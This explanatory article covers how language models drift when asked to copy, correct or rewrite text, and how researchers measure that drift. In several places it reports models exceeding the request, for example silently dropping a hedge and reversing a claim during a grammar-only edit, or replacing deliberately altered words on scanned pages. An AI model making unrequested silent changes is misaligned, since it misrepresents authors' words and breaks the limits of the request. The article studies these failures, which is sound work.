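# Faithful reproduction and normalisation when language models rewrite text

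## What counts as reproducing a text faithfully

People often ask a language model to work on an existing text, such as by copying a clause from a contract, typing up an interview, correcting a job application or improving an essay. A faithful result changes only what the person asked the model to change. Models often change more than that, mostly by replacing unusual wording with usual wording and evening out the tone, and they occasionally alter a claim. Normalisation means replacing unusual, informal, non-standard or mistaken forms with more common or standard ones, which is sometimes what the person wanted.

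A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text it receives, normally an instruction and the material to work on. Developers also give most models further training, called instruction tuning, on sample requests paired with suitable answers, so that the model carries out a request when it might otherwise just continue the text. When a model that answers directly copies a paragraph, it generates the text again token by token, whereas a word processor duplicates the stored characters. The model can therefore make mistakes even in plain copying, because at any token it can replace the right word with a more common one.

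### One passage under five instructions

Suppose a gardener sends a friend this message, which serves here as the source text, the passage that the model has to work on:

> We was down the alotment Sunday, and I reckon the frost might have done for the beans.

It has a misspelling ("alotment"), a dialect form ("we was") and a hedged claim about the beans. A faithful result is different for each of five common instructions.

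| Instruction | A faithful result |
|---|---|
| Copy | We was down the alotment Sunday, and I reckon the frost might have done for the beans. |
| Transcribe (the same words, left as a voice message) | We was down the allotment Sunday and I reckon the frost might have done for the beans. |
| Correct | We was down the allotment Sunday, and I reckon the frost might have done for the beans. |
| Improve | We were down at the allotment on Sunday, and I reckon the frost might have done for the beans. |
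| Rewrite | On Sunday we went to the allotment. I think the frost may have killed the beans. |

Copying a text leaves no room for judgement, so any slips in it stay. Someone transcribing a recording has to supply what the recording lacks, such as spelling and punctuation. If the speaker says "we was", the transcriber has to keep it because it is audible, but typing "alotment" would add a mistake, because nobody can hear whether a word has a double *l*. If the speaker had written "alotment" in a note, a strict transcription would keep it.

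"Correct" asks for a minimal edit, one that changes only what is wrong. "We was" is regular grammar in many English dialects and an error only by the standard of formal written English. That standard applies in a job application, so "were" is the right correction there. In a line of dialogue from a novel, the same edit would be overcorrection, a change to wording that was already right. If nothing indicates which standard applies, it is better for the model to leave "was" and mention it. A writer who wanted "were" can ask for it after reading the note, but a writer who wanted "was" may never notice that the model changed it.

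"Improve" is the vaguest of the five words. The version in the table smooths the grammar but keeps "I reckon" and "done for", since both are easy to understand and are how this person talks. Another editor might make different choices. "Rewrite" allows almost every word to change, but the model must still keep who went, where and when, and the opinion that the frost may have killed the beans.

Changing "alotment" to "allotment" is therefore an error when the task is to copy the text, but it is the only change needed when the task is to correct it. A version reading "the frost killed the beans" would be wrong in every row of the table.

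### Permitted change and three levels of text

The permitted change is what the instruction, read sensibly, allows the model to alter. Drift is any change in wording, tone or content beyond that, and a silent change is one the model makes without marking or reporting it. Faithfulness in this sense is separate from quality, so a version that has drifted may still read better than the original.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly change what counts as a faithful rewrite. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave models 300 personal stories with three different requests: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it. The first request requires a model to keep the story's claims but lets it change the style. The last doesn't specify what to keep, so the limits are a matter of common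 sense. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested narrower requests on student essays, including "minimal edits", which allowed only necessary corrections, and grammar revision, which allowed repairs to surface errors but no changes to content.

These requests differ in which of three levels of a text must stay the same. The first is wording, which is the words themselves with their spelling, punctuation and order. The second is voice and tone. Voice is the recurring habits of wording, grammar and self-reference that mark a text as one author's, and tone is the attitude a text conveys, such as formality, warmth, certainty or anger. The third is content, which is what a text claims and how strongly it claims it. Changing the voice, tone or content requires changing the wording, but many changes to the wording leave the other levels intact.

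Voice is hard to locate because it builds up over a whole text. Van Nuenen measured it indirectly, through 13 markers that include contractions, first-person pronouns, sentence length and the frequency of commas and dashes. Van Nuenen noted that these markers were not chosen to define voice, which literary theorists treat as a mixture of identity and social position. Researchers who study style statistically identify an author by a pattern of features rather than any single one. Expanding all forty uses of "don't" in a memoir to "do not" therefore changes its voice, even though expanding one changes only the wording. An author can approve each edit individually and still end up with a text that sounds like somebody else.

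A single phrase can also belong to more than one level. "I reckon" is both a habit of speech and a hedge, so an editor who cuts it for being chatty makes the gardener sound less like himself and more certain about the beans.

### Hard cases

Replacing "might" with "will" changes a text's content, even though it alters only one word. A patient who reads that a drug will cause drowsiness learns something different from one who reads that it might. None of the five instructions permits this change unless the user has asked for a firmer claim.

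Abdulhai and colleagues give a real example of a model removing a hedge, one of many cases in which models go beyond a request to correct only grammar. A student had written that since the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, dropped the "perhaps" in its grammar edit. It also reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the premise no longer supported the conclusion. The model had been given an expert's comments on the draft, which may explain some of the new material, such as a phrase about production costs, but the changes are still more than a grammar edit.

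Even tidying commas can change a text's factual claims. "The plot-holders who covered their beans lost nothing" is about some of the plot-holders. Adding a pair of commas, as in "the plot-holders, who covered their beans, lost nothing", makes it a claim about all of them. If the source text is ambiguous and the model cannot tell from the context which reading is true, it should ask, because correcting the punctuation would mean guessing at the facts.

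A softened slur is harder to judge, because the motive for the change may be decent. Suppose a witness statement quotes the slur a man shouted at his neighbour, and the model replaces it with "an offensive remark". This changes the content as well as the tone, because a reader can no longer tell what the man said or how serious it was. In a copy, a transcript or a correction, this is drift. A request to rewrite the episode for a children's newspaper would permit it, and someone polishing their own angry letter might welcome it as a suggestion. If a developer decides that its model should not print certain words at all, the model can leave a marked gap, so that the reader at least knows a word is missing.

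Whether a model should correct a name that looks misspelt depends on the evidence for another spelling and the purpose of the text. "Shakespear" in a school essay is safe to correct. "Clair" in a letter about a neighbour may be a slip for "Claire", or it may be her name, and a model that goes by frequency will pick the more common spelling, whether or not it is right. If "Claire" appears everywhere else in the letter, a correction is reasonable. Otherwise, the model should leave the name as it stands and query it. In a copy of a parish register, a misspelling has to stay even when the right spelling is certain, since a historian may want to know how the clerk heard the name.

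### Where the distinctions come from

Editors of old books worked through much of this long before computers. In *The Rationale of Copy-Text* (1950), the English bibliographer W. W. Greg drew the best-known distinction, between "substantives", the readings that affect the author's meaning or the essence of the expression, and "accidentals", such as spelling, punctuation and word division, which mainly affect how the text is presented.

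For most English plays of Shakespeare's time, the author's manuscript is lost and only printed editions survive. The compositors who set the type generally tried to keep the words of their copy, but they spelled and punctuated largely by their own habits, so each reprint took these accidentals further from the author's manuscript. A later edition might still contain the author's own revisions. Greg therefore separated accidentals from substantive variants. He advised editors to take the accidentals from the text closest to the lost manuscript, usually the earliest, and to judge the substantive variants one by one.

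Greg granted that punctuation can seriously affect meaning, but he still classed it as an "accidental", a matter of presentation, because his distinction was practical rather than philosophical. That was reasonable for an editor deciding which of several old printings to trust. It is less suited to automatic tidying, because a program that treats every comma as an accidental will sometimes change a claim. Greg's category of "substantives" also combines the choice of words with what the words assert, although rewriting can change the first without changing the second. Replacing "done for" with "killed" is a substantive variant in his scheme, but it doesn't change the claim about the beans.

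Manuscript transcribers face the same choice. A diplomatic transcription reproduces the document's own spelling, punctuation, abbreviations and errors as closely as type allows. A normalised transcription expands the abbreviations and regularises the spelling so that more people can read it. Both are respectable if the reader knows which one they are reading. Digital editors can record the original and regularised forms of a word side by side by following the guidelines of the Text Encoding Initiative, a widely used standard for marking up texts.

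An emendation is an editor's change to a reading that seems wrong, and it is silent when no note records it at that place. Editors accept some silent emendation if the introduction declares the whole class of changes, for instance that every long *s* has become a modern one. They object much more to undeclared changes. In *The Editing of Historical Documents* (1978), G. Thomas Tanselle attacked the tidying of letters and diaries in particular, because their slips and odd punctuation are part of the historian's evidence. A model that returns a clean paragraph with no list of changes is emending silently, and it has no introduction in which to declare a policy. Commercial copyediting calls for similar but milder restraint. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a standard handbook for the norm that edits should be small, targeted and respectful of the author's voice.

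Translation scholars use "normalisation" in a subtler sense. A translator has to replace all the wording, so changed words alone are not evidence of it. Mona Baker, who introduced large text collections to the field in the 1990s, used the term for a tendency to conform to the typical patterns of the target language, even to exaggerate them. Gideon Toury described a related "law of growing standardisation", under which translations replace relations peculiar to the original text with stock options in the new language, as when a strange metaphor becomes a familiar one. Scholars still dispute whether the tendency is universal. Dorothy Kenny, in *Lexis and Creativity in Translation* (2001), found that translators of German fiction made some inventive wordings conventional and matched others with inventions of their own. The idea applies well to "rewrite", where no single new word is a fault and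 the loss is visible only when someone compares what is unusual in the source text with what is unusual in the result.

### For and against normalising

Most people who ask for help with a text want it made more standard. Abdulhai and colleagues cite figures of over a billion people using language models each week, with a significant share of that use going to help with writing, such as revising emails. Readers judge writers by their mistakes, so someone who writes in a second language or has dyslexia may lose a job interview over spelling that has no bearing on the job. A tool that corrects these mistakes removes a disadvantage that richer people have long paid secretaries and editors to remove. Standard spelling also makes a text easier to search and translate. Tidying a transcript can also show respect for the speaker, because keeping every "um" and dropped consonant can make an intelligent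 person look foolish.

But texts are also used as evidence. Van Nuenen groups rewriting by language models with transcription, digitisation and the correction of scanned text, all of which alter what scholars later read. Readers of a personal story take features such as contractions, repetitions and first-person references as signs of a real person's experience, and scholars trying to establish who wrote a text treat such features as a fairly stable signature. If a model has evened them out, a scholar may attribute to the writer a pattern that came from the model. A court weighing a disputed statement would have the same difficulty.

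A further objection to unrequested changes is that the author has not consented to them, which matters even if no scholar ever sees the text. A person who asks for corrections has not agreed to sound more formal or more certain, and they cannot agree to a change they have not noticed. The demand for writing help shows that people want changes, but not which ones. When the words belong to someone else, as in a quotation or an interview, the user's consent may not be enough.

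Normalising is easiest to justify when it corrects surface errors in a text that the author submitted and will reread. It becomes harder to justify as the changes move from wording to voice, and there is very little justification for it when the result will replace an original that nobody has kept.

### What developers ask of their models

Two large developers have published documents on how they intend their models to behave. Anthropic warns that its model Claude may not always live up to its document. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version of its document, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

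In the first version of its Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI told its models never to refuse to translate, paraphrase or summarise text that the user had supplied, so long as the request added no new or significant information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI livre les clés du cadrage de ses modèles*. The February 2025 version allowed models to transform user-supplied text containing hazardous information or sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Rules like these mainly determine which texts a model may work on. The 2024 condition also bears on fidelity, but it covers only additions, so a model that softened a slur without saying so would not have broken it.

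OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It also retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That guidance covered more than writing style. It included whole sections on being curious and loving humanity, as thezvi complained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, so its removal is no sign that OpenAI has changed its mind about how a model should treat an author's prose.

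In a more relevant passage, which thezvi quotes from the new version, OpenAI rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's second thoughts as a decision already made. The example is about sending the email, but under the same principle a model asked to correct it would fix the spelling, leave the anger in, and perhaps remark on it. When a request is ambiguous, thezvi reports, the model should cover the plausible readings if it can, which for an editor might mean offering two versions.

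*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably does not want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. The example clearly rules out substantive changes to content, but it is less helpful for deciding how to preserve the author's voice, because flow depends partly on sentence length and connecting words, which are also part of that voice.

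Other parts of Anthropic's guidance fill some of the gap. Claude should attend to standards that the user wouldn't think to state. Anthropic's example is that a programmer probably doesn't want their code switched to another language, and by the same reasoning a writer probably doesn't want their dialect changed. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If it disagrees with what a user wants done to their own work, it may say so, but should then try to do it their way. When Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, Anthropic wants it to point them out without necessarily fixing them. An editor who followed that rule with the gardener's message would correct "alotment", leave "we was" unchanged, and add a line to say so.

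## How to measure what a rewrite has changed

A single score cannot show whether a rewrite is faithful. A large change in wording may leave the content intact, and a change of one word may reverse it. Researchers who want to know what a model has done to a text need to take five steps:

1. Decide what the instruction permits.
2. Align the two texts, so that each part of the rewrite sits beside the part of the source it came from.
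3. Measure wording, voice and tone, and content separately.
4. Compare the result with what people do when given the same job.
5. Read a sample of the rewrites next to their sources.

The permitted change has to come first because the same score can mean a bad copy or a good improvement.

Alignment matters because models rarely keep sentences in one-to-one order. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), a set of 57 automatic measures for rewritten arguments, pairs up the sentences of the two texts and records whether the model kept, split, merged, recombined, deleted or added each one. When Huber and Niklaus asked a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to improve student essays, merging was the most common operation, averaging three to eight merges per essay depending on the collection. A program that compared the tenth sentence of one text with the tenth of the other would report changes almost everywhere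 after the first merge.

### Edit distance and word error rate

Suppose a leaflet contains this sentence:

> The pill might help some people with mild pain.

Two models rewrite it.

> Rewrite A: The pill will help some people with mild pain.

> Rewrite B: Some people whose pain is mild could benefit from the pill.

Rewrite A makes a promise that the leaflet did not make. Rewrite B keeps the claim and changes nearly everything else.

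Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Word error rate counts these edits in words and divides by the length of the reference text, which here is the source:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the source

Rewrite A needs one substitution in nine words, a rate of 11%. Rewrite B needs at least 11 edits (nine substitutions and two insertions), a rate of 122%. The rate can exceed 100% because a rewrite can be longer than its source. Six of the source's words appear in B, but in a different order, and matching any of them would increase the total number of edits. An unrelated sentence of eleven words would also have a rate of 122%.

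Word error rate suits copying and transcription, where every difference matters, though evaluators still have to decide whether to count capitals and punctuation. The figures above exclude both, which would be a mistake in a test of exact copying. A larger weakness is that word error rate gives every edit the same weight, so replacing "might" with "will" counts the same as replacing "help" with "aid".

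### Word counts, stylistic markers and emotion words

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores the order. Let P(w) be the share of the source's words that are the word w, Q(w) the same share in the rewrite, and M(w) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) ÷ M(w)]

where each sum runs over all the words in that text. The result is 0 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share no words. In rewrite A, eight words keep their share and add nothing to the total. "Might" and "will" each occur in only one of the texts and add half of one ninth apiece, so the divergence is 0.11. Rewrite B comes to 0.40. It gets some credit for the words it shares with the source, unlike under word error rate, but it still looks like the more drastic change. And since order plays no part,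 "Some people with mild pain might help the pill" has a divergence of exactly 0. Short texts also tend to produce higher values than long ones, so nobody should compare a score for a sentence with a score for an essay.

Stylistic markers are closer to what readers mean by voice. Besides contractions and pronouns, van Nuenen's set includes the share of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "might") and lexical diversity. The simplest measure of diversity divides the number of different words by the total number of words. That figure falls as a text gets longer, because words repeat, so a model that only shortens a story will seem to have made its vocabulary more varied. Van Nuenen therefore used diversity measures that depend less on length.

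To show whether a marker has moved across a whole collection, researchers often use Cohen's d:

d = (average in the rewrites − average in the originals) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But d depends heavily on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. Suppose a set of stories averages three contractions per hundred words and the rewrites average two, both with a standard deviation of 2. The "pooled" version divides the difference by this spread among stories, which gives a d of −0.5. The "paired" version divides it by the standard deviation of the changes from each story to its rewrite. If almost every story loses about one contraction per hundred words, that standard deviation might be only 0.5, which gives a d of −2. Van Nuenen used the pooled version for function words, vocabulary and punctuation,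 and the paired version for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that a bigger d for contractions than for commas doesn't show that contractions changed more.

A model can also rewrite the same text differently each time, so Van Nuenen ran the rewriting three times on 50 stories. The median agreement between runs was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, which is high enough to attribute most of the shifts to the model rather than to chance.

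Emotion word lists are the usual quick measure of tone. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, used by van Nuenen and by Abdulhai and colleagues, links English words to eight emotions, such as anger and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment. The score for each emotion or sentiment is the share of a text's words that are listed under it. Abdulhai and colleagues also used LIWC, a program that sorts words into more than 90 grammatical and psychological categories. These word counts don't account for context, so "not happy" raises the score for joy. Text length also affects the scores. "Pain" is one word in nine in the leaflet and one in eleven in rewrite B, so B would look slightly less negative just because it is longer.

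### Comparing what the texts claim

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. Embedding similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two such lists, u and v:

cosine = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. Because embeddings give similar numbers to "help" and "benefit", they can be used to identify a paraphrase that shares few words with its source. They are much less sensitive to small words that change a claim. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of this weakness to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant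 funding that "may" be available. A version with "may very well" has a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

Entailment checks ask a more pointed question. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second. A rewrite keeps the content when

source entails rewrite, and rewrite entails source

Entailment needs to be checked in both directions. "The pill will help" entails "the pill might help", so a check in that direction alone would pass rewrite A. The opposite check fails, because "might" does not entail "will". In general, checking whether the source entails the rewrite catches additions and strengthened claims, while the reverse catches omissions and weakened ones. However, programs that test for entailment are trained models and can make errors in either direction.

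A claim-by-claim check gives a fuller record. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, studied how models revise paragraphs from computer science papers. A model listed the claims in each original paragraph and then marked each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. The rate for any outcome is simple:

rate = claims with that outcome ÷ all claims in the originals

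Liao and colleagues report a retraction rate and a "softening" rate, which combines weakened and limited claims. Both rates suit a study of excessive caution, but neither includes strengthened claims, so the fault in rewrite A would not raise them. The method also depends on how the checker divides a paragraph into claims, because a change to a claim the checker didn't list will be missed.

The commonest way to check content is now to ask another language model. A vague question such as "do these mean the same?" leaves the judge to decide what matters, so better designs ask about one property at a time. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which of two texts stated its main finding with greater certainty. The judge did not know which text was the original, and it chose from a five-point scale that ran from clearly one to clearly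 the other. Model judges can favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers put each pair to the judge twice, in both orders. If the two answers pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as a tie. They define certainty distortion as

certainty distortion = pairs with a difference in certainty ÷ all pairs

and split it into upward and downward shifts. A slight shift counts for as much as a large one, so the figure shows how often certainty changes and not by how much.

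Some texts have enough structure for a program to extract the facts and compare them directly. A parser for medical leaflets might record the treatment, the effect, who benefits and how certain the effect is, and then add up the matches:

similarity = sum of (weight of each field × match in that field)

A parser can treat 200 grams and 0.2 kilograms as equal and still detect a change from 200 grams to 800. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote parsers for 52 kinds of document. The method can only detect errors in fields the parser records, and it is hard to imagine a useful set of fields for a memoir.

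The table compares these measures on the pill example. The first four rows are calculations. The others are predictions that assume each method works as its designers intend, except for embedding similarity, where the prediction is based on the failures described above.

| Measure | Rewrite A ("will help") | Rewrite B ("could benefit") |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 11% | 122% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.11 | 0.40 |
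| Function words (44% in the source) | 44% | 55% |
| "Pain" as a share of all words (11% in the source) | 11% | 9% |
| Embedding similarity | Very high | Probably lower |
| Entailment in both directions | Fails | Passes |
| Claim-by-claim check | Strengthened | Kept |
| Model judge of certainty | More certain | No clear difference |
| Parser | Certainty field differs | All fields match |

Anyone who used only the top five rows would send rewrite B back and publish rewrite A. The word error rate still correctly describes how much wording B replaced, and the rise in function words may matter to someone studying style, but neither should be treated as evidence about content.

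### How well the measures agree with people

Validation studies compare automatic scores with human ratings of the same texts, usually by correlation, where 1 means the two vary together perfectly and 0 means they show no such relationship. The results depend heavily on which texts the researchers choose. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) tested measures of content preservation on rewrites that change a sentence's style, such as from rude to polite. On existing collections of system output, ordinary similarity measures did about as well as a large Llama 3 model used as a judge.

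Pauli and colleagues suspected that this was luck, because the good rewrites in those collections happened to stay close to their sources and the bad ones didn't. So they built a test of 500 samples, each with a source sentence and two rewrites. As in the pill sentences, one rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content intact, while the other changes the style a little and adds a deliberate error in the content. Three people rated each sample, and their ratings agreed well.

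| Measure | Correlation with people, existing system output | Correlation with people, new test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared sequences of words) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (matches words by their embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage over the other measures because its prompt named the intended style, so it could allow for changes the user had asked for. A similarity score treats every departure from the source as a loss. The right-hand column does not predict everyday performance, because real rewrites will seldom be as awkward as these and GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, generated four fifths of the samples. But it does show that a respectable correlation on ordinary output is poor evidence that a measure can recognise a changed claim.

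In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found the same weakness in working software. The system he audited compared instructions before and after rewriting and was supposed to raise an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The system was even worse at ranking edits that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should" than it was at ranking negations.

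People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing most of them, so a test built from natural examples can't separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. Frias therefore compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal proportions of words with the source. Given one of each, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer to the source 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so he doesn't conclude that embeddings ignore meaning. But the best threshold moved with the amount of shared wording, so no single threshold worked well. With only ten pairs for each condition and one annotator, the study shows that this failure exists but not how common it is.

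A high average similarity between originals and rewrites shows that the rewrites stayed on topic, but some claims may still have changed. In van Nuenen's study of personal stories, the average was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the rewriting changed form more than content. However, all 56 of Frias's harmful edits also scored above 0.83, though he used a different embedding model and much shorter texts, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Researchers also disagree about what a fall in similarity shows when the style has changed as well.

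Results from legal text are similar. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compares several measures with human ratings of whether a rewritten legal sentence keeps its meaning. Most had a low to moderate correlation with the ratings, and they regularly scored the rewrites higher than people did. In law, overrating a rewrite is more dangerous than underrating it, because an inflated score lets a faulty clause through.

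Entailment models may not reliably distinguish faithful rewrites from harmful ones. Frias reports on one that ranked faithful rewrites above harmful ones 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing, on a set written separately. Although this was a single model on a small test, the result is a good reason not to trust a checker that only its builders have tested.

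Model judges do better overall, though unevenly. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human ratings more closely than the traditional measures did, while Llama tended to do worse. This contrasts with Llama's strong result in Pauli and colleagues' test. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a comparison in which model judges beat older measures but still had only low to moderate correlations with human judgements, varying widely between methods. So a judge that works with one model, prompt and kind of text may not work with another.

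People often disagree on some of these tasks, which limits how well a judge can be validated against them. To validate their certainty judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts. The annotators' agreement with each other was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the consensus at least as well as the average annotator did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. That is adequate for estimating a rate over hundreds of sentences, but weak support for a judgement about any one of them.

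High agreement between a model judge and people can also be misleading. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of whether paraphrases preserved meaning exactly matched the human consensus in 83% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.68. In a separate check of whether altered questions could still be answered, the judge found only five failures in 2,400 samples. With so few failures, a judge that approved everything would also agree with people nearly all the time.

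A more demanding test is to plant known errors and count how many the judge accepts. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes such a test. Judging alone, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 58% to 68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, even though it had proposed those edits itself. Requiring approval from a second judge, a Qwen model, cut the figure to 18% or less. A lone judge is apparently weakest at catching changes of strength, such as "might" becoming "will". In a separate comparison with human labels, however, the pair rejected half of the edits that were correct by those labels, partly for faults that the labels did not cover.

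Liao and colleagues also planted errors to test a model that labelled unsupported qualifications sentence by sentence. The model caught 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of planted claims and genuine limitations. Their claim-by-claim tracking was less reliable. Two other models agreed with the main tracker about which writer retracted the most claims, but agreed less about which claims that writer had retracted.

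Changes to longer documents are even harder to measure. Laban and colleagues compared general-purpose measures with their own parsers on 9,851 pairs of documents. GPT-5.4 as judge had the highest rank correlation with the parsers, at 0.63, but this dropped to 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length and the judge could not rely on spotting a missing chunk. Edit distance penalised harmless rewording, while embeddings and judges gave high scores to documents with serious errors. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the parsers, since the study used them instead of human ratings as the reference.

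Judges can also react to changes that should make no difference. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tests 29 model-based measures of peer-review quality, using 4,044 rewrites that changed each review's wording but not its content. Many of the scores changed. A judge with this weakness could reward a model for polish when it was supposed to measure faithfulness.

### Why a study needs a human baseline

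Any measure of change adds together the changes that the instruction called for and the changes that went beyond it. In a copying task the whole score is drift, but nobody can calculate in advance how many words "improve this" should change. The practical substitute is to give the same text and instruction to competent people and measure what they do:

excess change = change made by the model − change made by people on the same text

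Abdulhai and colleagues could compare model rewrites with human revisions because their data included essays that 86 students had revised in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of around 0.2 to 0.3 from their first drafts. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5-mini reached nearly three times the human figure. The 0.48 would be hard to interpret without the students' results, which show that the model replaced considerably more vocabulary than the students did in response to the same advice.

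Van Nuenen mainly compares original stories with the models' versions of them. This comparison can show which way the models push a text and whether one model or prompt changes more than another, but not whether they change too much. Some of the stories are transcribed speech, and a human editor asked to improve one might also cut the repetitions and spell out the contractions. Cohen's d could be large whether the editor made these changes half as often as the model or just as often.

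The same problem affects the study by Belem and colleagues, in which models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 37.5% to 64% of paraphrases. Having the same judge score human paraphrases of those sentences would show how much of that is ordinary looseness in paraphrasing and how much is noise in the judge. The researchers cite earlier work in which around 30% of human-written findings were inflated on their way through the media, but that figure cannot serve as the baseline because a journalist trying to sell a story has a different task from someone asked to paraphrase a sentence.

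When comparing people with a model, both also need the same information. In one experiment, Liao and colleagues had models write paragraphs from a sheet of a paper's methods and results, then compared them with the published paragraphs. The authors' discussion sections contained more unsupported doubts than those of most models, because the authors knew about limitations that were not on the sheet. Liao and colleagues sensibly relied on comparisons between models there instead.

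Even the student essays are an imperfect baseline. The students were revising their own work and could change their minds, which a hired editor is not allowed to do. They could also revise as much as they liked, whereas some of the prompts asked the models for minimal edits. This favours the models, since a free revision ought to change more than a minimal one. The models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% under the minimal-edit prompt, while the students typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

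A baseline shows what human editors usually do, which is not always right, since they overcorrect too. Usual practice is about the best standard available for wording and voice, because custom sets the limits of the instruction there. It is not an adequate standard for content, because even if half of all human editors changed "might" to "will" in a leaflet, the change would still add a promise that the author had not made.

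### Reading a sample

Averages hide the worst cases and the reasons for them, so someone has to read the texts. Reading a random sample gives an estimate of how often rewrites go wrong, but a small sample can miss rare errors. If a reader finds no altered claims in 50 rewrites, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 rewrites with no altered claims.

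A second, targeted sample should contain rewrites that score well on the automatic measures but differ from the source in a number, a name, a negation or a word such as "might", "must" or "some". Software that highlights word-by-word differences makes these quick to check. Reading the rewrites can also explain a result that a score only detects. Belem and colleagues read findings that models had rewritten as news and saw that Claude and Gemini had adopted the habits of science journalism, opening with "Researchers have" and choosing verbs like "discovered", and had dropped the hedges.

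## Copying, transcribing and quoting word for word

When someone asks for a copy, any change is drift, and a program can find it by comparing characters. Transcription is harder to judge because the model first has to work out what is on the page or in the recording. Some of its mistakes are misreadings, and others are changes that make the text more normal. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, so the most useful tests contain words that a model would not expect.

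### Reading pages that contain errors

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Traditional OCR programs identify characters mainly by their shapes. Many organisations now use vision-language models (language models that accept images as well as text) instead. These models can output a likely word where the page has an unlikely one. Ordinary OCR tests rarely reveal this error, because their pages are clean and the likely word is nearly always right.

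Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, built a test called FaithC4 to expose the problem. They took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered the result as 1,455 legible single pages. Some words had their inner letters scrambled ("standard" became "sdanartd"), except on the Chinese pages. Others had characters swapped for lookalikes ("stsndord") or became random strings ("xkpmewqi"). The correct answer was always the altered text.

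The researchers tested eight general-purpose vision-language models, five that specialise in OCR, and two traditional OCR programs. They asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text and output nothing else, without mentioning errors. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for the traditional programs, 3.4 for the OCR specialists and 6.9 for the general-purpose models.

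Lee and colleagues then sorted the errors on scrambled words and counted how often each system had restored the word's usual form. The percentages they report, such as 27% for Qwen3.5-4B, must be shares of the errors, because the categories in their table add up to 100% and none covers words copied correctly. The paper describes them as shares of all altered words. Multiplying each percentage by the system's error rate gives an estimate of the share of all scrambled words that it restored, shown in the fourth column below.

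| System | Scrambled words it got wrong | Share of those errors that restored the usual word | Estimated share of all scrambled words restored | Errors on untouched words, clean page → scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
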